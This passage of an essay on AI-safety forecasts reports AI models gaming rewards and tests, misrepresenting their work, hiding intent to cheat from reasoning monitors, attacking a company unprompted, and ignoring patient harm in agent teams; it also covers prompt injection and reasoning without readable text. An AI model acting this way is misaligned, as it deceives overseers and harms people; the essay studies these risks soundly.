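Leike and colleagues tested two leading RL algorithms of the day, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to earn the visible reward fairly well but did poorly on the hidden score when it differed from that reward. The agents began with no knowledge and could only move in four directions, and nobody deployed anything like them at the frontier.

Çağatan and Zhao converted the worlds to text and tested four language models in them. In a world with a circular racetrack, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarding square and scored 12.7 out of about 45 on the hidden measure. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score by accident. It mistook the interruption square for an item to collect, moved into it, and concluded from the shutdown that it had picked up the item.

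Çağatan and Zhao conclude that models game their rewards even without training on the task, but some of this apparent gaming is probably confusion about the task. They left the goal out of the prompts because the models might have read about the gridworlds and could have recited the safe answer. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps of the racetrack, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22, closing more than half of the gap to the Thinking model, which scored 48.4 without being told the goal. The models had also been through RL on other tasks before the test, so the results don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

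The training experiments, in which Çağatan and Zhao applied RL to models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, are more informative. The visible reward rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. Using larger models or changing the training didn't solve the problem. They attribute this failure to the models' initial competence. An agent that knows nothing has to try actions at random and may find the safe route, while a language model quickly finds a rewarding strategy and stops exploring. Pretraining solves LeCun's problem of rare rewards, but it seems to create a new safety problem.

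The gridworlds took a lot of adaptation to reach this point, but the idea of comparing a reward that the agent learns from with a score that it never sees carried over easily. The choice of system also affected which problems the test suite could cover. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, human oversight and reward learning because these were hard to express as gridworlds, and all three later became major topics in language model research.

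### Reward gaming in 2025 and 2026

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides the best evidence that RL itself increases gaming. It presents eight situations in which a model can score well by doing something its developers wouldn't want. In one, a programming problem comes with a test whose expected answer is wrong, and the model games the task if it submits code that passes the test. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count.

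They then compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training that included RL for reasoning. Gaming increased in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. It rose by 56% from DeepSeek V3 to R1. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. This fits the idea that training is responsible, since much of the RL was on code. But greater ability explains some of the rise, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

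Among the frontier models tested, Grok 4 gamed its tasks the most and two Claude models the least. Grok 4 also had an unusually large RL stage, but one model isn't enough to establish a link between the size of that stage and gaming, and developers also differ in how carefully they fix faulty rewards. Telling a model not to exploit the task, or letting it give up, reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

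RL may not be the only cause. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds that models that cheat more on long tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as those about software that doesn't exist. This could reflect a general habit of bluffing. In many cases where a model misrepresented its work, its written reasoning contained no plan to deceive. A model can learn behaviour that earns reward without having reward as its goal.

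Developers see gaming in their own training too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for Gemini 4 Argon, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on gaming, cheating and overreach. The report also describes a small experimental run, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), in which signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% while the model mentioned it less in its reasoning. That run wasn't part of any production model, so it doesn't show how often Argon cheats.

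The 2016 diagnosis by Amodei and colleagues still applies almost completely, but their remedies apply less well. Sandboxes and combinations of several rewards are still sensible, but other suggestions, such as blinding an agent to how its reward works, are hard to carry out with a model that has read about RL. Today's developers rely largely on repairing tasks as models find loopholes, writing detailed marking rubrics, and changing the instructions a model sees during training. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that agents able to run code have many new ways to find unintended solutions.

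### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016, Christiano made a general argument for basing safety work on existing techniques. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that matches human abilities and is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of building one at over 10%, and thought safety researchers should make prosaic AGI their largest focus.

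One reason was that researchers could start at once, with real systems to experiment on. Another was that if AGI came soon, it would more likely be prosaic, and safety work would matter more because fewer people would have time to do it. He guessed that an hour of work might be worth ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years. He also thought that even if AGI did need new ideas, it would probably use many old ones too.

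He also argued that not knowing the details matters less than people think. Suppose the most likely design has probability p, and work on it is worthless if another design is deployed instead. A researcher who works on it can expect a fraction p of the value they would get with perfect foresight, so foresight multiplies the value by at most 1/p. If p is 25%, that is a factor of four. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the researcher can list the main possibilities. Few people in 2016 would have listed a chatbot pretrained on most of the internet and then given RL on mathematics problems. If that design had a probability of 2%, foresight would have multiplied the expected value of working on it by up to 50.

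The main objection came from some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought that nobody could make a prosaic AGI safe without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that no solution exists, and that strong evidence of impossibility would itself be valuable because it would give developers a reason to coordinate or change course. MIRI wasn't united on this, and its talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* from the same year called it plausible that future AGI would share many qualities with existing machine learning. Taylor (2016) added that solutions must still work on much more capable systems.

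Christiano's argument has done well as a forecast about technology. Frontier systems in 2026 are large neural networks trained by prediction and reward, and both methods were familiar in 2016. The transformer appeared seven months after his argument, so a strict reader could say that the known techniques were not enough. But Christiano expected most safety ideas to depend little on the choice of network, and training with human feedback moved from small Atari networks to transformers without much trouble. His 10% was only a lower bound, so we can't give it a Brier score.

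He also wrote that a superhuman prosaic system would most likely come from RL, because other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. From 2020 to 2023 this prediction seemed outdated, a product of the AlphaGo years. It now looks like his best, at least in mathematics and programming, where RL on checkable answers has driven much of the recent progress.

The dispute over feasibility is still open. Human feedback made chatbots much more useful and polite, but it works best where people can recognise a good answer. Its success hasn't shown that prosaic methods will be enough for systems whose work people can't judge, which was MIRI's concern and Taylor's condition.

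### What a partly correct forecast costs

The forecast that advanced AI would learn by reward was right about the method but wrong about its place in the training process, its importance and its timing, and each error caused its own problems.

The mistake about order hurt experiments most. Researchers had built tests for agents that start with no knowledge, and had to rebuild them for models that start with a lot. Results also carried over less well the more they assumed about the algorithm. Work on reward gaming assumes only that the reward differs from what people want, and almost all of it still applied. The interruptibility proof assumed a particular update rule and has had little direct use.

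In 2017, a researcher who overestimated RL's importance and thought only about reward had little reason to study what a network learns from imitating text, including the text's falsehoods and prejudices. By 2023 it was easy to underestimate RL, because it accounted for a percent or two of training and gaming the reward seemed to lead to little worse than flattery.

The error about the date may have done the most harm. Just over eight years passed between *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and o1, which is longer than most research grants or doctoral degrees. Some people kept working on reward gaming in the meantime, including Gao and his colleagues. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues still wrote in May 2026 that public, systematic tests of gaming were scarce, and Çağatan and Zhao said much the same a month later. *Concrete Problems* had called for such experiments in 2016. We can't tell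 how much of the delay was due to RL's decline, but a few research groups could have built these tests for very little money before o1 appeared.

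## Tool use and software agents

Training by reward can make a model better at acting, but the model can act only if someone connects it to software that carries out its commands. Long before language models were capable enough to make this useful, safety researchers were arguing about whether developers would do it.

### Tool or agent?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the group now called MIRI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he described both as programs that first calculate the action that best serves some aim. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best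 one but leaves the driving to the user.

Karnofsky thought a tool could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. He also thought the tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all existing software could run this way. This was partly a recommendation and partly a prediction we can test. If he was right, the most capable AI systems should mostly give advice and leave people to act on it.

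In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) disagreed about both the safety and the prediction. He pointed out that people can't check a plan they don't understand. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody can confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, the user has to trust the tool. Designing the tool to give answers that people find convincing could make matters worse, because the most convincing explanation might be misleading. On the prediction, he argued that most software already acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix automatically, and programmers involve a person only when the person's advice is worth the trouble of asking.

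*Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal, the best plan may be to have the AI itself pursue that goal. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay may have made the most accurate forecast of the period: "Question-answerer->tool->agent is a natural progression". The administrator described writing a program that answers a question and, once it did so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

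Karnofsky had considered whether people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and wrote that anyone who did so would be "deliberately ignoring conventional wisdom about what is safe". But he also expected that people could gradually give a tool more freedom to collect data, skipping human review of steps that had proved reliable. This is close to how companies later gave language models more freedom in general.

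### The economic case for agents

Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that competition would push developers towards agents. (Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, has revised the essay since, and it now mentions GPT-3, so its exact wording isn't all from 2016.) Part of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only one part of it gets faster. If a human takes up a fraction h of the total time and the machine's share becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

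1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The overall speedup can't exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. If a person accounts for half of a trading system's delay, for example, a faster AI can at most double the system's speed. The better the AI gets, the more its owner loses by keeping the person involved. Branwen accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the change, but expected the pressure to remove people to remain.

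Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do what a tool does, by answering and doing nothing else, but it can also choose what to look at, what to compute and what to learn from next. For example, to find a boundary on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.01, a learner needs roughly 100 random examples, but only about seven if it can pick each one to halve the remaining range.

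Branwen's argument implies that agents will replace tools wherever both are available and the agents work well enough. The test is whether customers and companies give up human approval of each step in exchange for speed. Branwen gave no date, so the forecast can be checked for direction but not for timing.

### Drexler's services

Both sides in 2012 mostly pictured advanced AI as a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead expected a large collection of services, each focused on a task such as translation, design or developing new AI. He called this comprehensive AI services. The collection would be general because it could produce a new service whenever somebody needed one, so no single service would have to do everything.

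Drexler expected people to want agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk published by EA Global in 2018, he said that "agents are not central, they are products." He argued that nobody would gain much from a single general agent that kept rewriting itself, because the same technology could provide the same benefits more easily as separate services.

His main evidence was how engineers built systems at the time. A system that needed vision and planning had a separate component for each, and a self-driving car that could hold a conversation would need more components. He doubted that developers would train one undifferentiated network for everything, and asked what inputs, internal design, outputs and training objective could suit conversation, driving and AI research at once.

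The slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) describe the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", which makes it harder to score as a forecast. A fair test is whether developers build broad systems by combining components trained separately for different tasks. A single network that did most of the tasks would be evidence against the model, but the existence of agents wouldn't.

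### How language models got their tools

For several years, the leading systems fit Karnofsky's description of a tool well. GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT produced text, and people decided what to do with it.

OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, was an early exception. It was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links and collect quotations by writing text commands. Its developers trained it first to imitate people doing research this way, and then with human feedback. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The developers judged the risk of harm from live web access to be small at GPT-3's level of ability but likely to grow.

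Meta's Toolformer, from February 2023, needed only a few human examples for each tool. A model with 6.7 billion parameters inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, and the researchers ran these calls. They kept a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the model's loss on the words that follow when it has both the call and the result. L⁻ is its loss with no call or with a call but no result, whichever is lower, and τ is a threshold. So the researchers kept a call if its result helped the model predict the rest of the text. They then trained the model on the text with these calls included, so that it learned when a tool was worth using.

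A month later, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop with a goal, a memory and web access. It became very popular within weeks, but it often repeated itself or lost track of the task.

Each connection between a model and an outside service still needed its own software. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for such connections, which OpenAI and Google adopted the following spring. Linking 10 AI applications to 100 services could take 1,000 connectors without a common format, but takes about 110 with it, one for each application and each service.

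Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard also improved quickly. On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks on which people score about 72%, Anthropic's Claude scored 14.9% in October 2024 and OpenAI's Operator scored 38.1% in January 2025. Coding agents such as Claude Code followed in February 2025. FutureSearch reports that in April 2026, two forecasters who already expected rapid progress moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, one of them partly because of "coding agents impressing in the real world".

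### Inside the loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. A typical loop works like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the model's input. This contains general instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool.
2. The model generates text. Instead of an answer, it writes a call in a fixed format, naming the command-line tool and the command that runs the tests.
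3. The scaffold recognises the format and checks whether its rules allow the command. It may also ask the user.
4. The scaffold runs the command and collects the output, perhaps an error message that points to line 42.
5. It adds the call and the output to the model's input, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model can now use the error message to write its next call, perhaps one that opens the file at line 42.
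6. The loop repeats until the model writes an ordinary answer with no call in it, or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

The system is a tool in Karnofsky's sense if step 4 displays the command for a person to run, and an agent if step 4 runs the command itself. He was right that programmers could separate the two, but his prediction failed because the difference is only a few lines of software, so anyone who wants an agent can have one. Many coding agents ask for approval before running a command but let the user turn that off, so users can switch between a tool and an agent by changing a setting.

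The loop also helps explain the delay between AutoGPT and useful agents. If a task takes n steps and each independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing them all is pⁿ. For 100 steps, that is 0.6% when p is 95%, 37% when p is 99%, and 90% when p is 99.9%. The formula is too pessimistic because real agents can recover from some mistakes by reading error messages, but it shows how a modest improvement in the model can suddenly make long tasks possible. Much of the actual improvement came from training models with reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind.

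Step 5 created a security problem that played little part in the 2012 debate. The tool's output goes into the same stream of text as the user's instructions, so if a web page contains commands addressed to the model, the model may follow them. Researchers call this prompt injection. It can affect a chatbot that only answers questions, but it is far more dangerous when the model can send emails or delete files.

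### Kokotajlo's forecast for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published the most detailed early forecast of these systems on 6 August 2021, four months before WebGPT. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) tells a story about each year from 2022 to 2026.

Much of the story is about what he called bureaucracies, programs in which several runs of a model divide up a job and one run's output becomes another's input. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that this was basically what people now call agent frameworks. The table shows how his main forecasts about these systems turned out.

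| Year in the story | Forecast | What happened | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "The first prompt programming libraries start to develop", along with the first bureaucracies | The library LangChain appeared in October 2022 and AutoGPT in March 2023 | Right | Right, or a few months early |
| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves, but this "doesn't work nearly as well as hoped" | OpenAI's o1 made long written reasoning work in September 2024 | Right about the method | Too late |
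| 2025 | "AIs can now play Diplomacy as well as human experts" | Meta's Cicero did well against people in November 2022 | Right | About three years too late |
| 2025 | "What's cool is making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs" | Developers concentrated on longer reasoning and on agents | Right | Right |
| 2025–26 | Agents grow out of models trained on games | Developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research | Wrong about the route | – |
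| 2026 | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" | Coding and computer-using agents became practical in 2025 and 2026 | Right | Right, or up to a year late |

Cicero's result in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, is less clear than the table suggests. Kokotajlo recalled to Collier that Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing an AI, and might have exploited it if they had. Kokotajlo had expected the Diplomacy system to lead to general assistants, but Cicero was specialised and did not. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He now thinks he should have worked out the cost, because a model needs a great many tokens to process moving images, and the feature would bring in little money.

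*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the story's first three years, including many about business and politics. It marks 19 as right, nine as partly right or ambiguous, and seven as wrong. (These are sums of the yearly figures; the published totals for the last two groups are eight and six.) The share marked fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, but the exact shares mean little because one person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition. The grader also thought the technical predictions did better than the social ones, which fits the largest miss, Kokotajlo's prediction that AI propaganda would help split the internet into separate ideological territories.

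Kokotajlo's forecast has a much better record than the surveys, although Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* is too generous in saying "He got it all right" before listing several exceptions. His method was to take the existing technology and ask, "What's the obvious next step once you've got this?" He admits that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He gave no probabilities, and one success doesn't show how often the method works.

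The same forecast was much easier to make by 2023. In April, soon after AutoGPT appeared, Seth Herd predicted in "Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape" that developers would turn language models into agents by adding parts for memory, planning and control. In June, Lilian Weng of OpenAI described much the same design and called it "a cool concept". Both were right about the direction, and Herd was right that it would soon become a focus of development. But the added parts mattered less than these descriptions suggested, because training moved much of the planning into the model. In the trial of three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the choice of scaffold made almost no difference to the success rate.

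### One general model in many roles

Karnofsky's critics were right on the question that divided them from him. The leading systems of 2026 act as agents, largely for the reasons Yudkowsky and Branwen gave. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, says that companies make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Karnofsky was forecasting AGI, so his supporters could say that his forecast hasn't been tested yet. But current systems are already moving away from the default he described, and the shift seems to speed up as they become more capable.

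Branwen's claim about intelligence has held up less well. Models give better answers when they can search and run code, but most of their knowledge still comes from predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool AI would learn. The current version of the essay allows for this, calling RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

The accuracy of Drexler's forecast varies by level of the architecture, and at the level of the network it was mostly wrong. One model now translates, writes programs, interprets images and plans, although driving still relies largely on separate systems. Text turned out to be the common format he had asked about. Conversation, code and tool calls can all be written as tokens, and a model can be trained on all of them by predicting the next token. Developers train the experts inside a model such as Kimi K3 together as parts of one network, so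 these experts are not services in Drexler's sense.

His prediction about training was more accurate. He expected developers to pool the experience of many deployed copies and train centrally, because N copies gather experience N times as fast and share the cost of training. Deployed language models do mostly stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, though companies differ in how much user data they train on.

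The services view fits the surrounding software quite well. Developers often divide a large job among several agents, such as a manager, programmers and reviewers. But these are usually copies of one model with different instructions and tools. Drexler expected developers to specialise each component by how they built and trained it, but they mostly do so through instructions.

This difference matters a good deal for safety because Drexler hoped that separate services could check one another. If two independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they are copies with the same blind spots, both will miss it 20% of the time, so the second review adds nothing. Real copies fall somewhere in between because their instructions and inputs differ.

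### When safe agents form an unsafe team

Drexler also warned that services working together might develop risky behaviour that none of them had alone, and called for research on it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem, in which a model that behaves well alone behaves worse when copies of it work as a team. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. The manager split the job into eight parts, and the programmers could not contact one another.

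In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but an untreated case is fatal. The targets were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

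With some models, the teams gave up much more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

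Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and so less likely to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover the harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone in a run had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This adjustment can't prove the cause, since something else might have made some runs both less careful and less safe. On the news job, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

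The researchers tried obvious remedies, such as a group chat and several forms of peer review, including reviews focused on safety, but these didn't work reliably. The best results came from making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together, these measures brought the teams back to roughly the single agent's level on the sepsis job. They did the same for most models on the news job, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

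These results probably overstate how often teams behave worse, because the researchers chose jobs on which earlier work had found a gap. In a further test on consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most of the other models. All the models tested were from Anthropic.

The agent forecast was right that safety researchers needed to study systems that act, but it gave them little reason to study how copies of one system divide responsibility. The services forecast did give them a reason, even though it was wrong about what the parts would be. The remedies may also transfer well to new architectures. Appointing a safety lead requires neither access to a model's internal values nor a transformer, so it could work with a different kind of network if that network follows instructions and can work in a team.

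## Whether models will keep reasoning in readable text

Nobody knows how much longer the leading models will write out their reasoning in ordinary language. Safety researchers have relied heavily on that text for only about two years, and there is already good evidence that it is becoming less informative. A handful of developers can partly decide whether models keep reasoning in readable text.

### Where the written reasoning came from

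In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large language model solves arithmetic problems much better if its prompt includes a few examples with the working written out. Eight such examples raised the score of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57% on a set of school mathematics problems. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then got a similar improvement from a version of GPT-3 by adding only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Neither method changed the network or its training.

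Developers later trained models to reason this way, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) dates the company's first convincing results to mid-2023. That was more than a year before OpenAI released o1, so outsiders forecasting in early 2024 lacked the most important evidence.

This training also made the text more useful for safety. If a developer rewards only the final answer, the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that the reasoning may then contain things the developer penalises in answers, such as an intention to cheat. By contrast, when an ordinary chatbot thinks aloud on request, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes.

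The structure of transformers is another reason to expect the text to matter. Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, and it can return to the bottom layer only if the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input. A network with L layers can therefore do about L steps that each depend on the last before it has to write something, and about nL if it writes n tokens. With 100 layers, that is about 100 steps without writing and 100,000 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

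Korbak and colleagues distinguished two reasons why a model's plans might appear in its written reasoning. A hard task may require the model to write its reasoning down (necessity), and on an easier task the model may tend to do so anyway (propensity). Necessity is the stronger safeguard because a tendency can disappear. But even necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part could be missing.

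Researchers soon used the text to spot problems in training and testing. Models that were exploiting a faulty reward sometimes wrote "Let's hack", and their reasoning could also reveal that a test was broken or that the model knew it was being tested. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

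### What Korbak and colleagues expected in 2025

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists four threats to readable reasoning. Reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary English, because only the answer is rewarded. Developers could train on the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. Training on the answers could also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both. And a new architecture could let models reason without text.

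To preserve monitorability, Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. Korbak and colleagues did not want developers to preserve monitorability in every case, because some kinds of training on the reasoning might make models much better behaved.

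### Designs that reason without text

Meta's Coconut, from December 2024, feeds the network's internal state back in as input. Normally, the final internal state h_t gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, looks up the list of numbers that represents it, and uses that list as the next input, x_{t+1}. Coconut skips the choice of token and sets

x_{t+1} = h_t

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. The internal state in Coconut was a list of 768 numbers, which can hold far more. A small GPT-2 model was trained to use this state, starting with written solutions whose steps were gradually replaced with internal ones. But each internal state depends on the one before, so they must be computed in order, which makes training less parallel than for a standard transformer.

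Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, take a different approach. They run the same group of layers several times before writing each token:

h_r = F(h_{r−1}), for r = 1 to R

F is the group of layers, h_r is the internal state after r passes, and R is the number of passes. In Nanbeige4.2-3B, which Raschka gives as a simple example, each token passes through the same 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44.

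| Model | Date | Parameters | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | December 2024 | 124 million | Feeds internal state back as input | 34% on school mathematics, against 43% with written steps; 97% against 78% on a logic test |
| Huginn | February 2025 | 3.5 billion | Repeats 4 core layers, on average 32 times in training | Reasoning improved with more passes; it could use 64 |
| Ouro | October 2025 | 2.6 billion | Repeats 48 layers 4 times | Matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many tests |
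| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July 2026 | 3 billion | Repeats 22 layers twice | A third pass helped too little to justify its cost |
| Loopie | July 2026 | 20 billion, 2 billion active | Makes two passes | Its developers say it overcomes the usual advantage of extra parameters over extra passes |

Coconut comes closest to reasoning without text, since it can chain internal steps across many positions. A looped model still has to write a token after a fixed number of passes, and it carries forward only what an ordinary transformer would. The recurrent layers in Kimi K3 don't raise the same concern because they pass memory from token to token only within a layer, so a result from the top of the network can still return to the bottom only as text.

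Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. Looping alone can't explain that reduction, because running 22 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 44 different layers once. It does clearly reduce the memory needed to store the parameters. Raschka also describes a 2025 design, Mixture-of-Recursions, that chooses the number of passes for each token. It performed worse than an ordinary transformer at the smallest size tested, but matched and often outperformed it at larger sizes. As with the LSTM comparison, testing only small models would have favoured the wrong design.

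The number of passes has fallen as looped models have grown, from 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests from this trend that a few passes may be most efficient. That would make models more likely to keep reasoning in readable text, but the largest model in the comparison has 20 billion parameters, and nobody has published a test at frontier scale.

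### The reports about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, and that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026) points out that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. (Neuralese is reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.) Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some recurrence, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a network with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

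Astra is probably the first leading system with looped layers, though OpenAI has not published its design. Nobody has reported a leading system that works like Coconut.

A factor of two may be less reassuring than it sounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of problem that a model could solve without writing. If that relationship held, doubling the number of layers would multiply the length by

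2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6

The figure of 1.3 is uncertain, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Still, Geoffrey Irving of AISI reports that experts on circuit complexity (the theory of what networks of simple operations can compute) told him something similar, that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, asked whether OpenAI could increase the number of passes later. Adding depth to an ordinary transformer requires training a deeper network. Some looped models, such as Huginn, can use extra passes with little or no further training, while others become unpredictable when they run more passes than they were trained with. OpenAI hasn't said which kind Astra is, if it is looped.

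### How readability fades without a new network

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that both necessity and propensity are weakening. AISI measured the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing any working, rating difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most six for the models AISI had tested before. The true jump could be smaller because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, a caveat AISI gave for an earlier version of this estimate. Other kinds of work may also depend more on writing things down than the mathematics tested here.

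AISI also found that newer models are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

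Much of the loss of monitorability seems to come from ordinary progress. OpenAI's November 2026 study of how monitorability changes over a model's lifecycle tracked how well models could reason without text and control what their text contains. Models that learned to predict text better in pretraining were better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase control. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with pretraining and asks every leading developer to publish the same comparison. Better prediction is the main aim of pretraining, so developers can't easily avoid this effect by choosing a different network.

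Models' control over their chains of thought increased very quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented their limited control as reassuring. But according to the Astra system card, OpenAI's published safety assessment, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning only 1.7% of the time at moderate lengths, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%. A safety plan that relied on the March finding would have needed revision within six months.

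OpenAI attributes Astra's decline in monitorability mainly to greater intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay from September 2026, agrees that greater intelligence explains much of the decline but argues that the decline is too steep for that to be the only cause. OpenAI's March research had found that reinforcement learning reduced control, but control rose during Astra's training. Looping or an unnoticed training error could have contributed. Only OpenAI has the models needed to separate these causes.

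Developers can also lose readability by penalising what a model writes. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intent to cheat. The model learned to hide its intent and still cheated often, so a developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Baker and colleagues advised against putting strong direct pressure on written reasoning. Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic did, and suggests this may be why earlier Claude models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that rewards that don't match what the developer wants can also reduce readability, even when nobody scores the reasoning.

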